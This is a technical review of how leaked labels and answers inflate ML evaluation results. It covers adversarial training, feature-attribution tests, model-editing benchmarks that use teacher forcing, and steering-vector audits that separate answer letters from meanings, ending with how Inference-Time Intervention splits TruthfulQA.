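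A later result seemed to show that label leaking can occur even when adversarial images are made without the true labels. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the label-free step to make adversarial images. The network correctly classified 95.2% of FGSM images at ε = 16, compared with 92.3% of unaltered ones. They concluded that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training.

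To explain this, they compared the gradient at each original image with the gradient at its altered version. In a smaller network trained the same way, the two gradients pointed in slightly opposite directions when ε was between about 1 and 3. At that distance, the image has moved past a peak in the loss, so moving it further in the direction that was supposed to raise the loss lowers it instead.

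However, Na and colleagues withheld the labels only during training, and still used y_true to generate their FGSM test images. On test images altered without the label, the same network scored 90.7% at ε = 16, below its score on unaltered images. So accuracy rose above the normal level only when the true label was used to generate the test images. Their result still changes the explanation, because it suggests that leakage can occur without the network learning a code that links patterns to labels, if a step meant to lead away from the true class leads towards it instead. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports this effect in a training run that had broken down, where the attack moved most of the previously misclassified images into their correct class.

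The effect also depends on the training setup. On ImageNet, a network that Kurakin and colleagues trained with the label-free step scored 76.3% on unaltered images and 76.2% on FGSM images at ε = 8, so there was no net gain in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gain disappeared when Na and colleagues added training images altered using other networks, and accuracy on FGSM images at ε = 16 fell to 72.9% or lower.

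Kurakin and colleagues advised against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other method that uses the true label, and suggested using the predicted label instead. Later work mostly tested with stronger iterative attacks, especially projected gradient descent (PGD). It also found a broader reason to distrust scores from one-step attacks such as FGSM. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network's accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on its training images. In an example from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy against a PGD attack collapsed around the 13th pass through the training data, while accuracy against FGSM jumped. *ZeroGrad* (2021) likewise notes that the FGSM score on training data keeps rising during such a collapse. Anyone who looked only at the FGSM score would therefore mistake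 the failure for progress. *Fast is better than free* addresses this by checking PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping when it drops.

PGD normally uses the true label too, but that is legitimate in a robustness test, which is meant to measure worst-case performance. An attacker who knows the answer makes the test harder. Label information inflates a result when it helps the method being evaluated, as it would in a steering study.

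### Explanations built for the true class

A *feature attribution* method scores each part of an input, such as each word of a medical note, by its influence on a model's prediction. Widely used methods such as SHAP and LIME do this for one class at a time. For example, they might score each word by how strongly it supports "the patient will return to hospital", or the opposite. The experimenter has to choose the class, and *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) showed that choosing the true class leaks the label.

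The leak appears in a common test of explanations. The experimenter keeps each input's highest-scoring features, say the top 10%, hides the rest, and has a second model predict the label from what remains. The explanation scores well if the second model gives the true label a high probability. Jethani and colleagues trained this second model on inputs with random parts hidden, so that it could not adapt to any one explanation method.

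Their main lemma states that for some data and some method that uses the true label,

E[log F(y | x_top)] > E[log F(y | x)].

F is the true probability of a label given the visible features, x is the whole input, and x_top is the part the explanation keeps. In words, part of the input predicts the label better than the whole input does. Hiding features cannot add information about a patient, so the extra information must come from the choice of which features to hide.

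Their proof uses a small example. Each input has two features, x₁, which is a random number between 0 and 1, and x₂, which is always 0.5. The label is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2 and otherwise 0. If x₁ is 0.2, the full input gives label 1 a probability of 0.35 and label 0 a probability of 0.65. x₁ alone gives the same probabilities because x₂ never varies, but x₂ alone gives each label a probability of 0.5 because it reveals nothing about x₁.

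Now suppose an explanation method knows the label and keeps whichever feature makes that label look likelier:

- If the label is 1, it keeps x₂, and the probability of the true label rises from 0.35 to 0.5.
- If the label is 0, it keeps x₁, and the probability of the true label stays at 0.65.

The probabilities for the two labels now add up to 1.15, which is impossible for any forecast made without knowing the outcome. Averaged over all values of x₁, the log-probability of the true label rises from −0.650 with both features to −0.550 with one, equivalent to raising a typical probability from 52% to 58%. The method only leaves out evidence against the true label, without altering any feature or stating the label.

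In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a discharge summary might support a 55% chance that a patient will return to hospital. If the explanation hides the word "denies" in "pt denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%.

A second lemma proves that a method that does not use the label cannot produce this effect, because it has only the input to work with, and processing the input cannot add information about the label. The same holds for methods that explain the predicted class, since the model computes its prediction from the input. Explaining the predicted class can still mislead by making that class look more likely for a particular patient than the full record supports, but this is overconfidence, not label leakage.

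The experiments covered three clinical tasks: detecting a fault in the heart's electrical conduction from electrocardiograms, grading diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and predicting from discharge summaries whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Jethani and colleagues tested seven methods that explain one class at a time. When they built the explanations for the true class, many of these methods scored higher with part of the input than with all of it on all three tasks.

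These scores alone do not prove leakage, because the second model is imperfect and might work better with fewer features. To measure this effect, the paper tests two new methods that never use the label, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL. The second lemma rules out leakage for these methods, so any amount by which they outscore the full input must come from the second model's errors. FastSHAP-KL slightly outscored the full input on the retinal photographs, as did SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries, but by less than the methods that used the label. The paper therefore attributes most of those methods' excess to leakage. The same kind of control would suit a steering experiment, because the gain from a version that cannot use the test labels estimates how much of the apparent improvement comes from measurement error.

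SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL are also the proposed remedy. They value a set of features by how closely the prediction from that set matches the prediction from the full input. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over all possible labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and so does not require the true label. In the two-feature example, such a method always keeps x₁, which reproduces the full prediction exactly, and the score stays at −0.650.

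Withholding the label may be enough on its own, though. When Jethani and colleagues had the seven ordinary methods explain the predicted class, the methods designed to match the full prediction no longer had a consistent advantage. The best of them was clearly ahead on retinal photographs, with an average log-probability of −1.400 against −1.443 for the best ordinary method. The two groups were nearly equal on electrocardiograms (−0.068 and −0.069), and the ordinary methods were slightly ahead on discharge summaries (−0.614 against −0.618).

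Choosing a class can also be harmless if the class is the same for every input. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing. A chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule favour that prediction can explain the "stops growth" class for every molecule, whatever its label.

### Model editing: building with the answer and scoring with it

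Model editing makes a language model give a specified answer to a specified question without retraining the whole model. A typical edit pairs the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with the answer "Horacio Coppola". Some editing methods change a small part of the model's weights, and others, such as GRACE and WISE, store the new answer in an added memory.

All these methods build the edit from the correct answer to a test question. In a steering study meant to show that a model has become more accurate, this would be item-level leakage. It is legitimate in editing, because correcting a model's mistake requires knowing the right answer, and the claim is only that the model will now give this answer, not that it has become better at finding answers. Researchers should still withhold the answer during the test, because later users will not supply it.

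Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the usual test of model editing supplies the true answer. They tested six editing methods, which averaged about 96% success on the usual test. The average was 38.5% on a more realistic test, using questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly before the edit. The questions came from a new benchmark, QAEdit, but its difficulty does not explain the drop. The averages over three models also fell on two older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

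The realistic test differs from the usual one in four ways:

- It puts a task instruction in front of the question.
- It lets the model continue from its own words instead of feeding it the correct ones.
- It lets the model finish its output naturally instead of cutting it at the length of the correct answer.
- It has another language model judge the answer instead of counting matching tokens.

Leakage does not explain all of the drop from 96% to 38.5%, because only the changes to the words and the length remove information about the answer. To separate the causes, Yang and colleagues changed one element at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions.

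*Teacher forcing* means feeding the model the correct preceding tokens at every step, as Kuratov and colleagues did in their lenient test of text recovery. If the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the edited model starts with "Pablo", it loses a point for the first word, but it is then given "Horacio" and only has to continue with "Coppola".

Later words are often easy to guess from earlier ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give the example of "Massachusetts", which is likely to be followed by "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. A model that gets only the first of these four words wrong would score 75%.

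They also measured how much teacher forcing helps an unedited model. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 ZsRE questions and separated those where its own response agreed with the reference answer from the rest. With teacher forcing, the model got 40.6% of tokens right on the questions where it had agreed and 37.6% on the others, so the score barely distinguished facts the model knew from facts it didn't.

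The length of the correct answer also leaks. If the correct answer has three tokens, the usual test checks only the first three tokens of output and misses any mistake after them. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the question was "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?" and the correct answer was "April 1st". The edited model wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd", but the first two words look right. In other cases, the model kept repeating the answer or went on to an unrelated fact.

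The table shows how many percentage points each editing method lost when Yang and colleagues removed one of the leaks. They ran each comparison once with the bare question and once with a task instruction.

| Editing method | Correct tokens withheld, bare question | Correct tokens withheld, with instruction | Correct length withheld, bare question | Correct length withheld, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
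| FT-M | 0.0 | 13.7 | 79.8 | 22.3 |
| ROME | 1.8 | 7.9 | 47.6 | 22.7 |
| MEMIT | 3.6 | 12.1 | 42.5 | 17.5 |
| GRACE | 0.2 | 37.6 | 69.1 | 0.3 |
| WISE | 14.3 | 24.6 | 65.4 | 37.4 |

With a bare question, the length of the answer matters far more than its words. The methods lose an average of 61 points without the correct length and 4 without the correct words. With an instruction, the average losses are almost equal, at 20 and 19 points, although the length still matters more for four of the five methods. The exception is GRACE, whose success rate with an instruction could hardly fall further, because it was 0.3% even when Yang and colleagues cut the output at the correct length.

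The comparison is not exact, because Yang and colleagues counted matching tokens to test the effect of the words but used a language model as judge to test the effect of the length. The loss of 61 points also overstates how often the edit itself failed, since an output that repeats the right name three times still gives the right answer, even if a strict judge marks it wrong. An instruction helps the model stop, so the 20-point figure is probably a better guide to what the length leak hides in ordinary use.

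Teacher forcing also reveals the length of the correct answer, since it scores exactly as many positions as that answer has tokens. Researchers who stop feeding the model the correct tokens but still cut its output at the correct length have removed only part of the leaked information.

### Editing tests in 2026

Editing research has changed its tests only in part. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, describe teacher forcing as widely adopted, and retested three recent editing methods with and without it. These are the percentages of success on the edited questions:

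| Model | With teacher forcing | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 45.7 | 18.1 |
| After AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 |
| After RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 |
| After UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 |

The leak also raises the unedited model's score, so each method's improvement over that model changes much less than the method's own score. AlphaEdit scores 50 points above the unedited model with teacher forcing and 60 points above it without, while UltraEdit scores 44 points above it with teacher forcing and 40 without. Reporting the unedited model's score under the same test would therefore have exposed much of the inflation.

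However, a baseline cannot correct the ranking of methods. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports scores both with teacher forcing and with the model continuing from its own words. After a long series of edits to Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit scored 98.6% with teacher forcing, ahead of the paper's own method, GLIME, at 95.8%. When the model continued from its own words, AlphaEdit fell to 20.1% and GLIME to 77.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit fell from 91.2% to 60.4%.

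Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, remove one leak by letting the model continue from its own words, but keep the other by fixing the output length to that of the correct answer. They report an overall score of at least 0.93 through 50,000 edits, where competing methods had collapsed or declined. That comparison may well hold, but the test would not detect a model that gives the right answer and then contradicts it.

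Several papers from the second half of 2026 still use teacher forcing. *EngramEdit* (2026) scores ZsRE answers by giving the model the preceding tokens of the reference answer. *KLOD* (2026) also uses the traditional teacher-forced protocol, although only 40 of its 3,000 CounterFact answers (1.3%) have more than one token. Teacher forcing can hardly inflate those scores, because a one-token answer has no earlier tokens to reveal, but the test still doesn't measure what the model writes after the answer.

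Teacher forcing can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) studied edits to the last layer of a small model that takes images and text. An edit for reading Arabic handwriting improved the score under teacher forcing but lowered it by 0.012 when the model wrote freely. The paper's partial fix was to check each edit on the edited model's own output.

Researchers still feed models the correct tokens partly because strict matching against a reference answer can be too strict. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) uses stricter measures than earlier work in most of its tests, but goes back to feeding the correct tokens when it checks whether an edit has damaged unrelated ZsRE facts. Models often phrase these answers differently from the reference, so strict matching gives scores close to zero. Liu and colleagues found the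 same with their unedited model, which matched the reference exactly on only 0.5% of the questions where its answer agreed in substance.

For unrelated facts, Liu and colleagues propose a test that needs no reference answer. It measures how much the model's predictions change after the edit. This test cannot show whether the edit itself worked, because someone still has to check the new answer against the intended one. But they can do that after the model has finished writing, when the intended answer can no longer affect the output.

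## Tests of what steering vectors carry: concepts, answer letters or a preferred label

In the model-editing experiments, the test gave answers away. A steering score can also mislead because the vector contains the answer format, such as a letter or a label word. Two audits from August 2026 tested how much of a steering effect comes from such features. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built a vector and then renamed the answer options. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, applied a vector to questions the model could already answer. Both found vectors that mostly reproduced a feature of the answers used to build them.

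This is not label leakage in itself, because both teams built their vectors without the test questions. Only Yuan and Vlachos used test answers, and only to decide when to steer.

### Renaming the answer options

Gao and colleagues worked mainly with NormBank, a collection of everyday behaviours labelled "taboo", "normal" or "expected" depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, counts as expected for a chef and taboo for an engineer. They paired scenarios that had the same setting and behaviour but different labels, and showed the model each scenario with the options A (taboo), B (normal) and C (expected). Each prompt ended with "Answer:", and they recorded the activations there, just before the model gives its letter. The taboo-to-expected vector is the average activation for the expected scenarios minus the average for the taboo ones.

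A model that judges correctly is about to write C after an expected scenario and A after a taboo one. The vector may therefore contain "expected minus taboo", "C minus A", or both. A test with the original letters cannot distinguish these possibilities. Gao and colleagues' method, *cross-encoding evaluation*, changes only how the test presents the options.

Suppose the test now uses A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. The same steered run gives two measurements:

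- The *semantic-label effect* is the amount by which steering raises the log-probability of A relative to B, because A now means expected and B means taboo.
- The *extraction-index effect* is the amount by which steering raises C relative to A, the letters that had those meanings when the experimenters built the vector.

Suppose steering raises the log-probability of C by 2.0, lowers that of A by 1.0 and lowers that of B by 0.7. The extraction-index effect is then 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0, and the semantic-label effect is −1.0 + 0.7 = −0.3. The vector has moved the model slightly away from "expected" because it still raises the probability of the letter C.

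The measured effects are similar to this invented example. The table gives averages over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected), after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Extraction-index effect (original letters) | Semantic-label effect (meanings) |
|---|---|---|
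| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

An effect of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the favoured option by about 100. After remapping, steering still multiplied the odds of the originally favoured letter by 20 to 62, but the odds of the intended meaning by only 0.4 to 9.

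The last three rows allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from letters and how much from meanings, because in each row two labels swap letters and the third keeps its own. If letters and meanings each add a fixed amount that is the same for all three vectors, their effects on each other's score cancel out over these rows. The averages are then 3.63 for letters and 0.92 for meanings. Their sum, 4.55, is close to the original gain of 4.63, so about four fifths of that gain came from the letters.

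In these tests C was always on the third line, so the vector might have favoured that line rather than the letter. To check, Gao and colleagues also used X/Y/Z and 1/2/3 as identifiers and shuffled the lines, which gave 108 versions of the test. In all four models the effect followed the identifier more than the line, but it was much weaker with the new identifiers. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers, so most of the effect there was specific to the letters A, B and C.

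The models' unsteered accuracy averaged only 47–51%, where guessing gives 33%. The letters also had the larger effect on the 309 pairs that models solved correctly under all six assignments, so confusion about the options does not seem to explain the result.

### Where the letters enter the vector

When Gao and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of the scenario, before the question and options appeared, the effect on the original letters fell by 98.3%, from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. The effect on the meanings also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, so the early vector avoided the letters mainly because it had little effect overall.

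*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) treats the choice of text and token position as a design decision separate from the formula for the vector. Gao and colleagues cite its finding that activations recorded when the model is about to act give particularly effective vectors. In a multiple-choice test, the model has already read the answer letters by that point. The prompt format can also greatly change a vector's direction. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from the same examples with seven types of prompt. The cosine similarity between these vectors ranged from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86, although their average steering effects were similar.

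To find which part of the vector acts on the letters, Gao and colleagues computed the gradients of the model's preference between each pair of letters. The main gradient directions form a small subspace, with 4 to 16 dimensions depending on the model. They split the vector into a part inside this subspace and a part perpendicular to it:

v = v_in + v_out, so that ‖v‖² = ‖v_in‖² + ‖v_out‖².

The inside part made up 15.4% of the squared norm but, when added alone, kept 96.3% of the effect on the original letters. The outside part made up the other 84.6% and kept 1.0% of the effect. A vector can therefore look largely unrelated to the answer letters and still affect the answer almost entirely through them.

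The subspace consists of directions that influence the letters, so some concentration was inevitable. Random vectors inside the same subspace are a fairer comparison, and they had an effect of 0.009, compared with 0.207 for the part of the steering vector inside the subspace.

The relative effects of the meanings and the letters also depended on depth. Halfway through the models, the meanings had a slightly larger effect than the letters. The letters had the larger effect at all three later depths tested, and the difference was greatest three quarters of the way through.

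### Cases where the meaning had the larger effect

Qwen2.5-7B behaved differently from the other three models. Over the 108 versions of the NormBank test, its semantic-label effect was 2.20 and its extraction-index effect was 1.55. On MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen favoured the label's meaning under all five remappings, while Llama, Mistral and Gemma favoured the original letters on average.

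On Social Chemistry 101, a collection of actions labelled "bad", "ok" or "good", the meaning had the lead under every remapping when results were averaged over the four models. This may be due to the choice of layers rather than the dataset, because Gao and colleagues steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma at middle layers for this experiment, and the meaning also had a small lead at those layers on NormBank. Rerunning the experiment at the later layers would show whether the task or the layer made the difference.

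They also tested the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had published for Llama 2. The vectors for hallucination and refusal kept 94–110% of their effect when the options swapped letters, so they did not depend on A and B. But passing this test does not guarantee that a vector changes what a model does outside multiple choice. The refusal vector strongly favoured refusal in multiple-choice questions, but when the model wrote freely, three AI judges found no increase in refusals (−0.13 on a ten-point scale, with an interval that includes zero). The sycophancy vector showed the opposite pattern, with no gain in multiple choice and an increase of 1.11 points in free writing.

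### A vector built from missed contradictions

Yuan and Vlachos studied a task with two possible answers, "entailment" and "contradiction". For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct almost always answered "entailment", so it was right on 99.7% of 11,427 entailment items and on none of 4,957 contradictions.

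To repair this, they built a vector by subtracting the mean activations of failures from those of successes, and added it at layer 13 of 16. A short derivation shows what such a vector contains. Suppose the activations for an item are the sum of a part for its content and a part for the model's output, u_con for "contradiction" or u_ent for "entailment". Let p be the share of successes in which the model outputs "contradiction", and q the same share among failures. The output part then averages p·u_con + (1 − p)·u_ent for successes and q·u_con + (1 − q)·u_ent for failures. Subtracting gives

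v = (difference in content) + (p − q)(u_con − u_ent).

Yuan and Vlachos report in their appendix that they used 100 contradictions that the model classified correctly after seeing examples in the prompt, and 100 that it missed. All the successes ended in "contradiction" and all the failures in "entailment", so p = 1 and q = 0. Both groups contained the same kind of item, so much of the content cancels, but the full difference between the two output words remains. If only the successes had examples in the prompt, the vector also includes whatever those examples changed.

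Yuan and Vlachos call this the *label–outcome confound*. If every item has the same correct answer, a model is right exactly when it gives that answer, and collecting more such items cannot separate the two. Their formula for the confound, entailment minus contradiction, has the opposite sign to the derivation, but the vector pushed Llama towards "contradiction", as the derivation predicts.

When they applied vectors of this kind only to the rule families that require "contradiction", accuracy on those families reached 100% in all four models they steered, and the other families were unaffected. They then ran an audit they call *cross-rule transfer*:

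1. Find rule families on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
2. Steer every item in those families.
3. Count how many correct answers turn wrong, and which answer replaces them.
4. If accuracy collapses and most errors consist of the label that the vector was supposed to restore, classify the vector as a label bias.

On 500 entailment items, Llama's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 wrong answers were "contradiction". A vector built from the model's failures on MNLI similarly lowered accuracy to 35.4% on relations the model had handled well.

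A collapse does not prove that the vector contains only a label, because a real repair could also have side effects. Another of their experiments tested this more specifically by having the model write out its reasoning before giving a label. Steering only at the final label repaired 100% of the contradictions, while steering only during the reasoning repaired none.

### Controls and limits of the contradiction audit

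If the vector only favours a word, raising that word's score directly should have the same effect. Yuan and Vlachos tested this by adding a constant to the target label's logit (its score before conversion to a probability). Applied to all families, this *logit bias* corrected roughly 5,000 errors but made 5,196 correct answers wrong, lowering overall accuracy from 69.6% to 68.3%. The vector also scored 68.3%. When restricted to the contradiction families, both scored 100%.

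The two methods also had identical accuracy on three other reasoning benchmarks. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because any two methods that produce the same constant answer must get the same score. Llama answered "entailment" to everything before steering and "contradiction" to everything afterwards, which lowered its accuracy on SpartQA, a test of spatial reasoning, from 71% to 29%.

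A vector from randomly shuffled success and failure labels also turned every answer into "contradiction", which scored 100% on a test containing only contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos attribute this to the confound, saying that the successes were mostly entailment items and the failures mostly contradictions. That description conflicts with their appendix, and shuffling should make p and q equal on average anyway. With 100 items in each group, p − q would typically be about 0.07 in either direction. A possible explanation is that they rescaled every vector to the same length, which can bring even a small leftover label difference back to full strength. If so, about half of all shuffles should push answers towards "entailment" instead, which repeated shuffles could check.

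For the cross-model control, the researchers fitted a linear map from Llama's activations to those of Qwen-3.5-9B and used it to transfer Llama's vector to Qwen. Qwen's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 96.6%, whereas a random map left it at 6.2%. They conclude that the two models represent the output labels in similar directions. But a shared direction for recognising contradictions might transfer just as well, so this result doesn't show whether the vector carries a label or a concept.

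One of Yuan and Vlachos's cases does not fit the label explanation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B rarely produced an answer in the required format, and steering raised its score on two benchmarks from 0% to 100%. Yuan and Vlachos say the vector made the model output a label that happened to be right, but no single label could be right on every item because the benchmarks included both labels. Better formatting may have revealed judgements the model was already making. However, when they searched its unsteered output for either label, it got only 12% right on one of the benchmarks.

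A more serious doubt is that the fall to 40.4% occurred at a strength of 1.5, while the paper lists 100% accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. That 100% seems to contradict the paper's statement that no strength restores contradictions without destroying entailments. If the figure covers only contradictions, the baseline listed with it should be 0%, not 69.6%, because the unsteered model got no contradictions right. A transfer test at strength 0.5 would show whether the fall also occurs at a lower strength.

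The transfer result also comes from a single one-billion-parameter model. Qwen-3.5-9B started at 45.2% on the entailment rules, below the required 95%. Its vector pushed towards "entailment" and raised the score to 74.2%. This is consistent with a label bias but cannot show damage to an existing skill. Gemma-4-E4B met the threshold, but Yuan and Vlachos give no transfer result for it. They also did not measure the angle between the vector and the directions of the two output words, which would have tested their explanation directly.

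### When the switch contains the answer

The perfect repair depended on *oracle gating*, an oracle intervention that uses the answer key to decide when to steer. Yuan and Vlachos steered only on certain rule families, but every item in those families had the answer "contradiction", so knowing the family also revealed the answer. Writing "contradiction" for each of these items would have scored 100% without a model. Yuan and Vlachos state that the gated version is a best case that nobody could deploy without a way to classify the task.

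Switching steering vectors by task is legitimate if users know the task and the task does not determine the answer. For example, a translation service can apply a translation vector to every request.

Some methods predict the correct answer instead of taking it from an answer key. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), whether the steering vector is added or subtracted depends on whether an argument is valid, which is also what the model has to judge. The method infers validity from the activations, using examples from the training set. One version, K-CAST, compares the activations with those of nearby examples, and it raised accuracy in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 15 points.

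A learned switch may not carry over to other tasks. *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) implemented K-CAST for identifying fallacies and found that it switched on for 98% of tokens, so it was barely selective. Every version of steering lowered performance on that task. The replication succeeded only on logical arguments that closely matched the examples used to build the vectors. There, removing a direction for how believable a conclusion is, instead of adding one for validity, brought Qwen3 to 100%.

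*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier on the correct yes/no answers to validation questions, then steers the model towards the classifier's predicted answer on each test question. This is legitimate, but the steered model's accuracy should be judged against the classifier's own, because a user could take the classifier's prediction as the answer without any steering.

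An answer key can still be useful in a controlled comparison if both sides use it equally. In *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) transferred vectors between models and used the correct answer to choose each vector's sign. They compared the vector for a test story with a vector of equal length from another story that had the same answer label. Any general push towards that label should be about the same for both.

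On Moral Stories, a dataset about whether actions follow social norms, a group of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models reached 93.5% accuracy with the story's own vector (an oracle result), 84.9% with the substitute and 85.9% without steering. In a second group, of Qwen-related models, a general answer direction had a strong effect, but the story's own vector did no better than the substitute. On another dataset, about story endings, using the story's own vector didn't improve accuracy in either group. Comparing the story's own vector with the substitute is a sharper test than the transfer from Llama to Qwen, because it can separate a push towards a label from information about the particular item.

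### Proposed remedies

Yuan and Vlachos suggest three ways to keep a preferred label out of a vector: balancing the classes, projecting out the label direction and swapping the labels. They did not test these methods, but Gao and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence on each.

In the formula above, *balancing* means choosing successes and failures so that p = q, which removes the label term. This requires all four combinations of correct answer and output. Without added examples, Llama gave only about 31 wrong answers on entailment items and no correct ones on contradictions, so balance is hardest to achieve where the confound is worst.

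Letters are easier to balance because the experimenter assigns them. Gao and colleagues built vectors under all six assignments of A, B and C and averaged them. Each label gets each letter in two of the six assignments, so the letter differences cancel. In the 108-version test, the original letters were ahead of the meanings by 0.58 on average before balancing, and the meanings were ahead by 0.96 with the balanced vector. For Mistral, the letters stayed slightly ahead. The gain under the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, while the gain when the model answered with the label words rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

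The balanced vector did not improve the models' judgement of the scenarios. Gao and colleagues tested whether a model rated the more acceptable of two matched scenarios higher, such as the chef over the engineer, and found that accuracy was 0.25 to 0.73 points lower than with random vectors. A fixed vector that pushes a model towards "expected" does so for both scenarios, regardless of which is more acceptable.

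Balancing the data does not make the model's response independent of the letters either. When Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built vectors for *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, they randomised which answer was A or B, and which was "Yes" or "No". On some datasets the vectors still worked much better when the desired answer was B, and on others when it was A, which they call *steerability bias*. Reporting results separately for each letter would reveal this bias, which an overall average can hide.

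Correct answers are also often the ones to which a model already assigns a higher probability, and balancing doesn't remove this regularity. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated correctness from this initial preference by applying one correct-minus-wrong vector to Gemma-3-4B on tests of social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model initially preferred, even when that answer was wrong. Such a vector can raise the average probability of correct answers by making the model more confident where it is already right, without correcting any mistakes.

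*Projection* subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the label direction u, leaving v − (v · u / ‖u‖²)u. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test by splitting the vector into parts inside and outside the letter subspace. The outside part had almost no effect on the letters, as intended, but its effect on the meanings was also only 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector. Projection therefore removed the artefact but did not reveal a strong concept, which makes it more useful for checking a vector than for repairing one.

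*Swapping labels* means presenting the same item with different answer words, so that correct answers don't always use the same word. It works only if the model understands what the new labels mean and sometimes answers correctly with them. Gao and colleagues' models passed a comprehension check in 62 of 72 combinations of model, assignment and identifiers. In Yuan and Vlachos's pilot tests, Llama still missed every contradiction when the labels were "Yes" and "No" or "A" and "B", so swapping labels would not have produced the correct answers that were missing.

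Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used a stricter test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a series of moves and write down each state. They then edited the activations behind one written state, leaving the text unchanged, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the edited state. It did so on 80% and 91% of items in two versions of the task, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly. A constant push towards one preferred label would not produce this change. Ordinary steering vectors for changing tense and translating into Spanish gave no such sign of recreating a natural state. They were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in activations when the model does the task unaided, and had little effect when scaled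 down to that size.

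## How published steering studies split, select and score

Readers can check a steering result for label leakage only if the paper states which questions were used to build the vector, which to choose the settings and which to compute the score. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), the method mentioned earlier for making answers more truthful, is a useful example because its paper reports most of this and later studies copied much of the procedure.

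### How ITI uses TruthfulQA

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) builds its method from TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers. The paper joins each question to each of its answers, which gives 5,918 texts labelled true or false, about seven per question.

ITI changes the output of *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all, and each head outputs 128 numbers. The procedure has five steps:

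1. Run the model on the labelled texts and record every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear probe on four fifths of the data to tell true answers from false ones, and measure its accuracy on the remaining fifth.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, subtract the mean output for false answers from the mean output for true ones to get a direction θ.
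5. While the model writes an answer, replace the head's output h with h + ασθ, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ and α sets the strength.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 use labels. Labels also influence K and α, which Li and colleagues chose with a sweep on 81 questions.

The final evaluation used two-fold cross-validation, with the folds split by question. Each question was therefore scored with a vector built from the other half of the questions, which rules out item-level leakage. This also rules out pooled leakage, except where two questions about the same misconception fell into different halves.

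The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness alone. ITI raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%, and that of LLaMA-7B itself from 30.5% to 43.5%. Random directions left LLaMA-7B at about 31%, so disturbing the heads is not enough to produce the gain.

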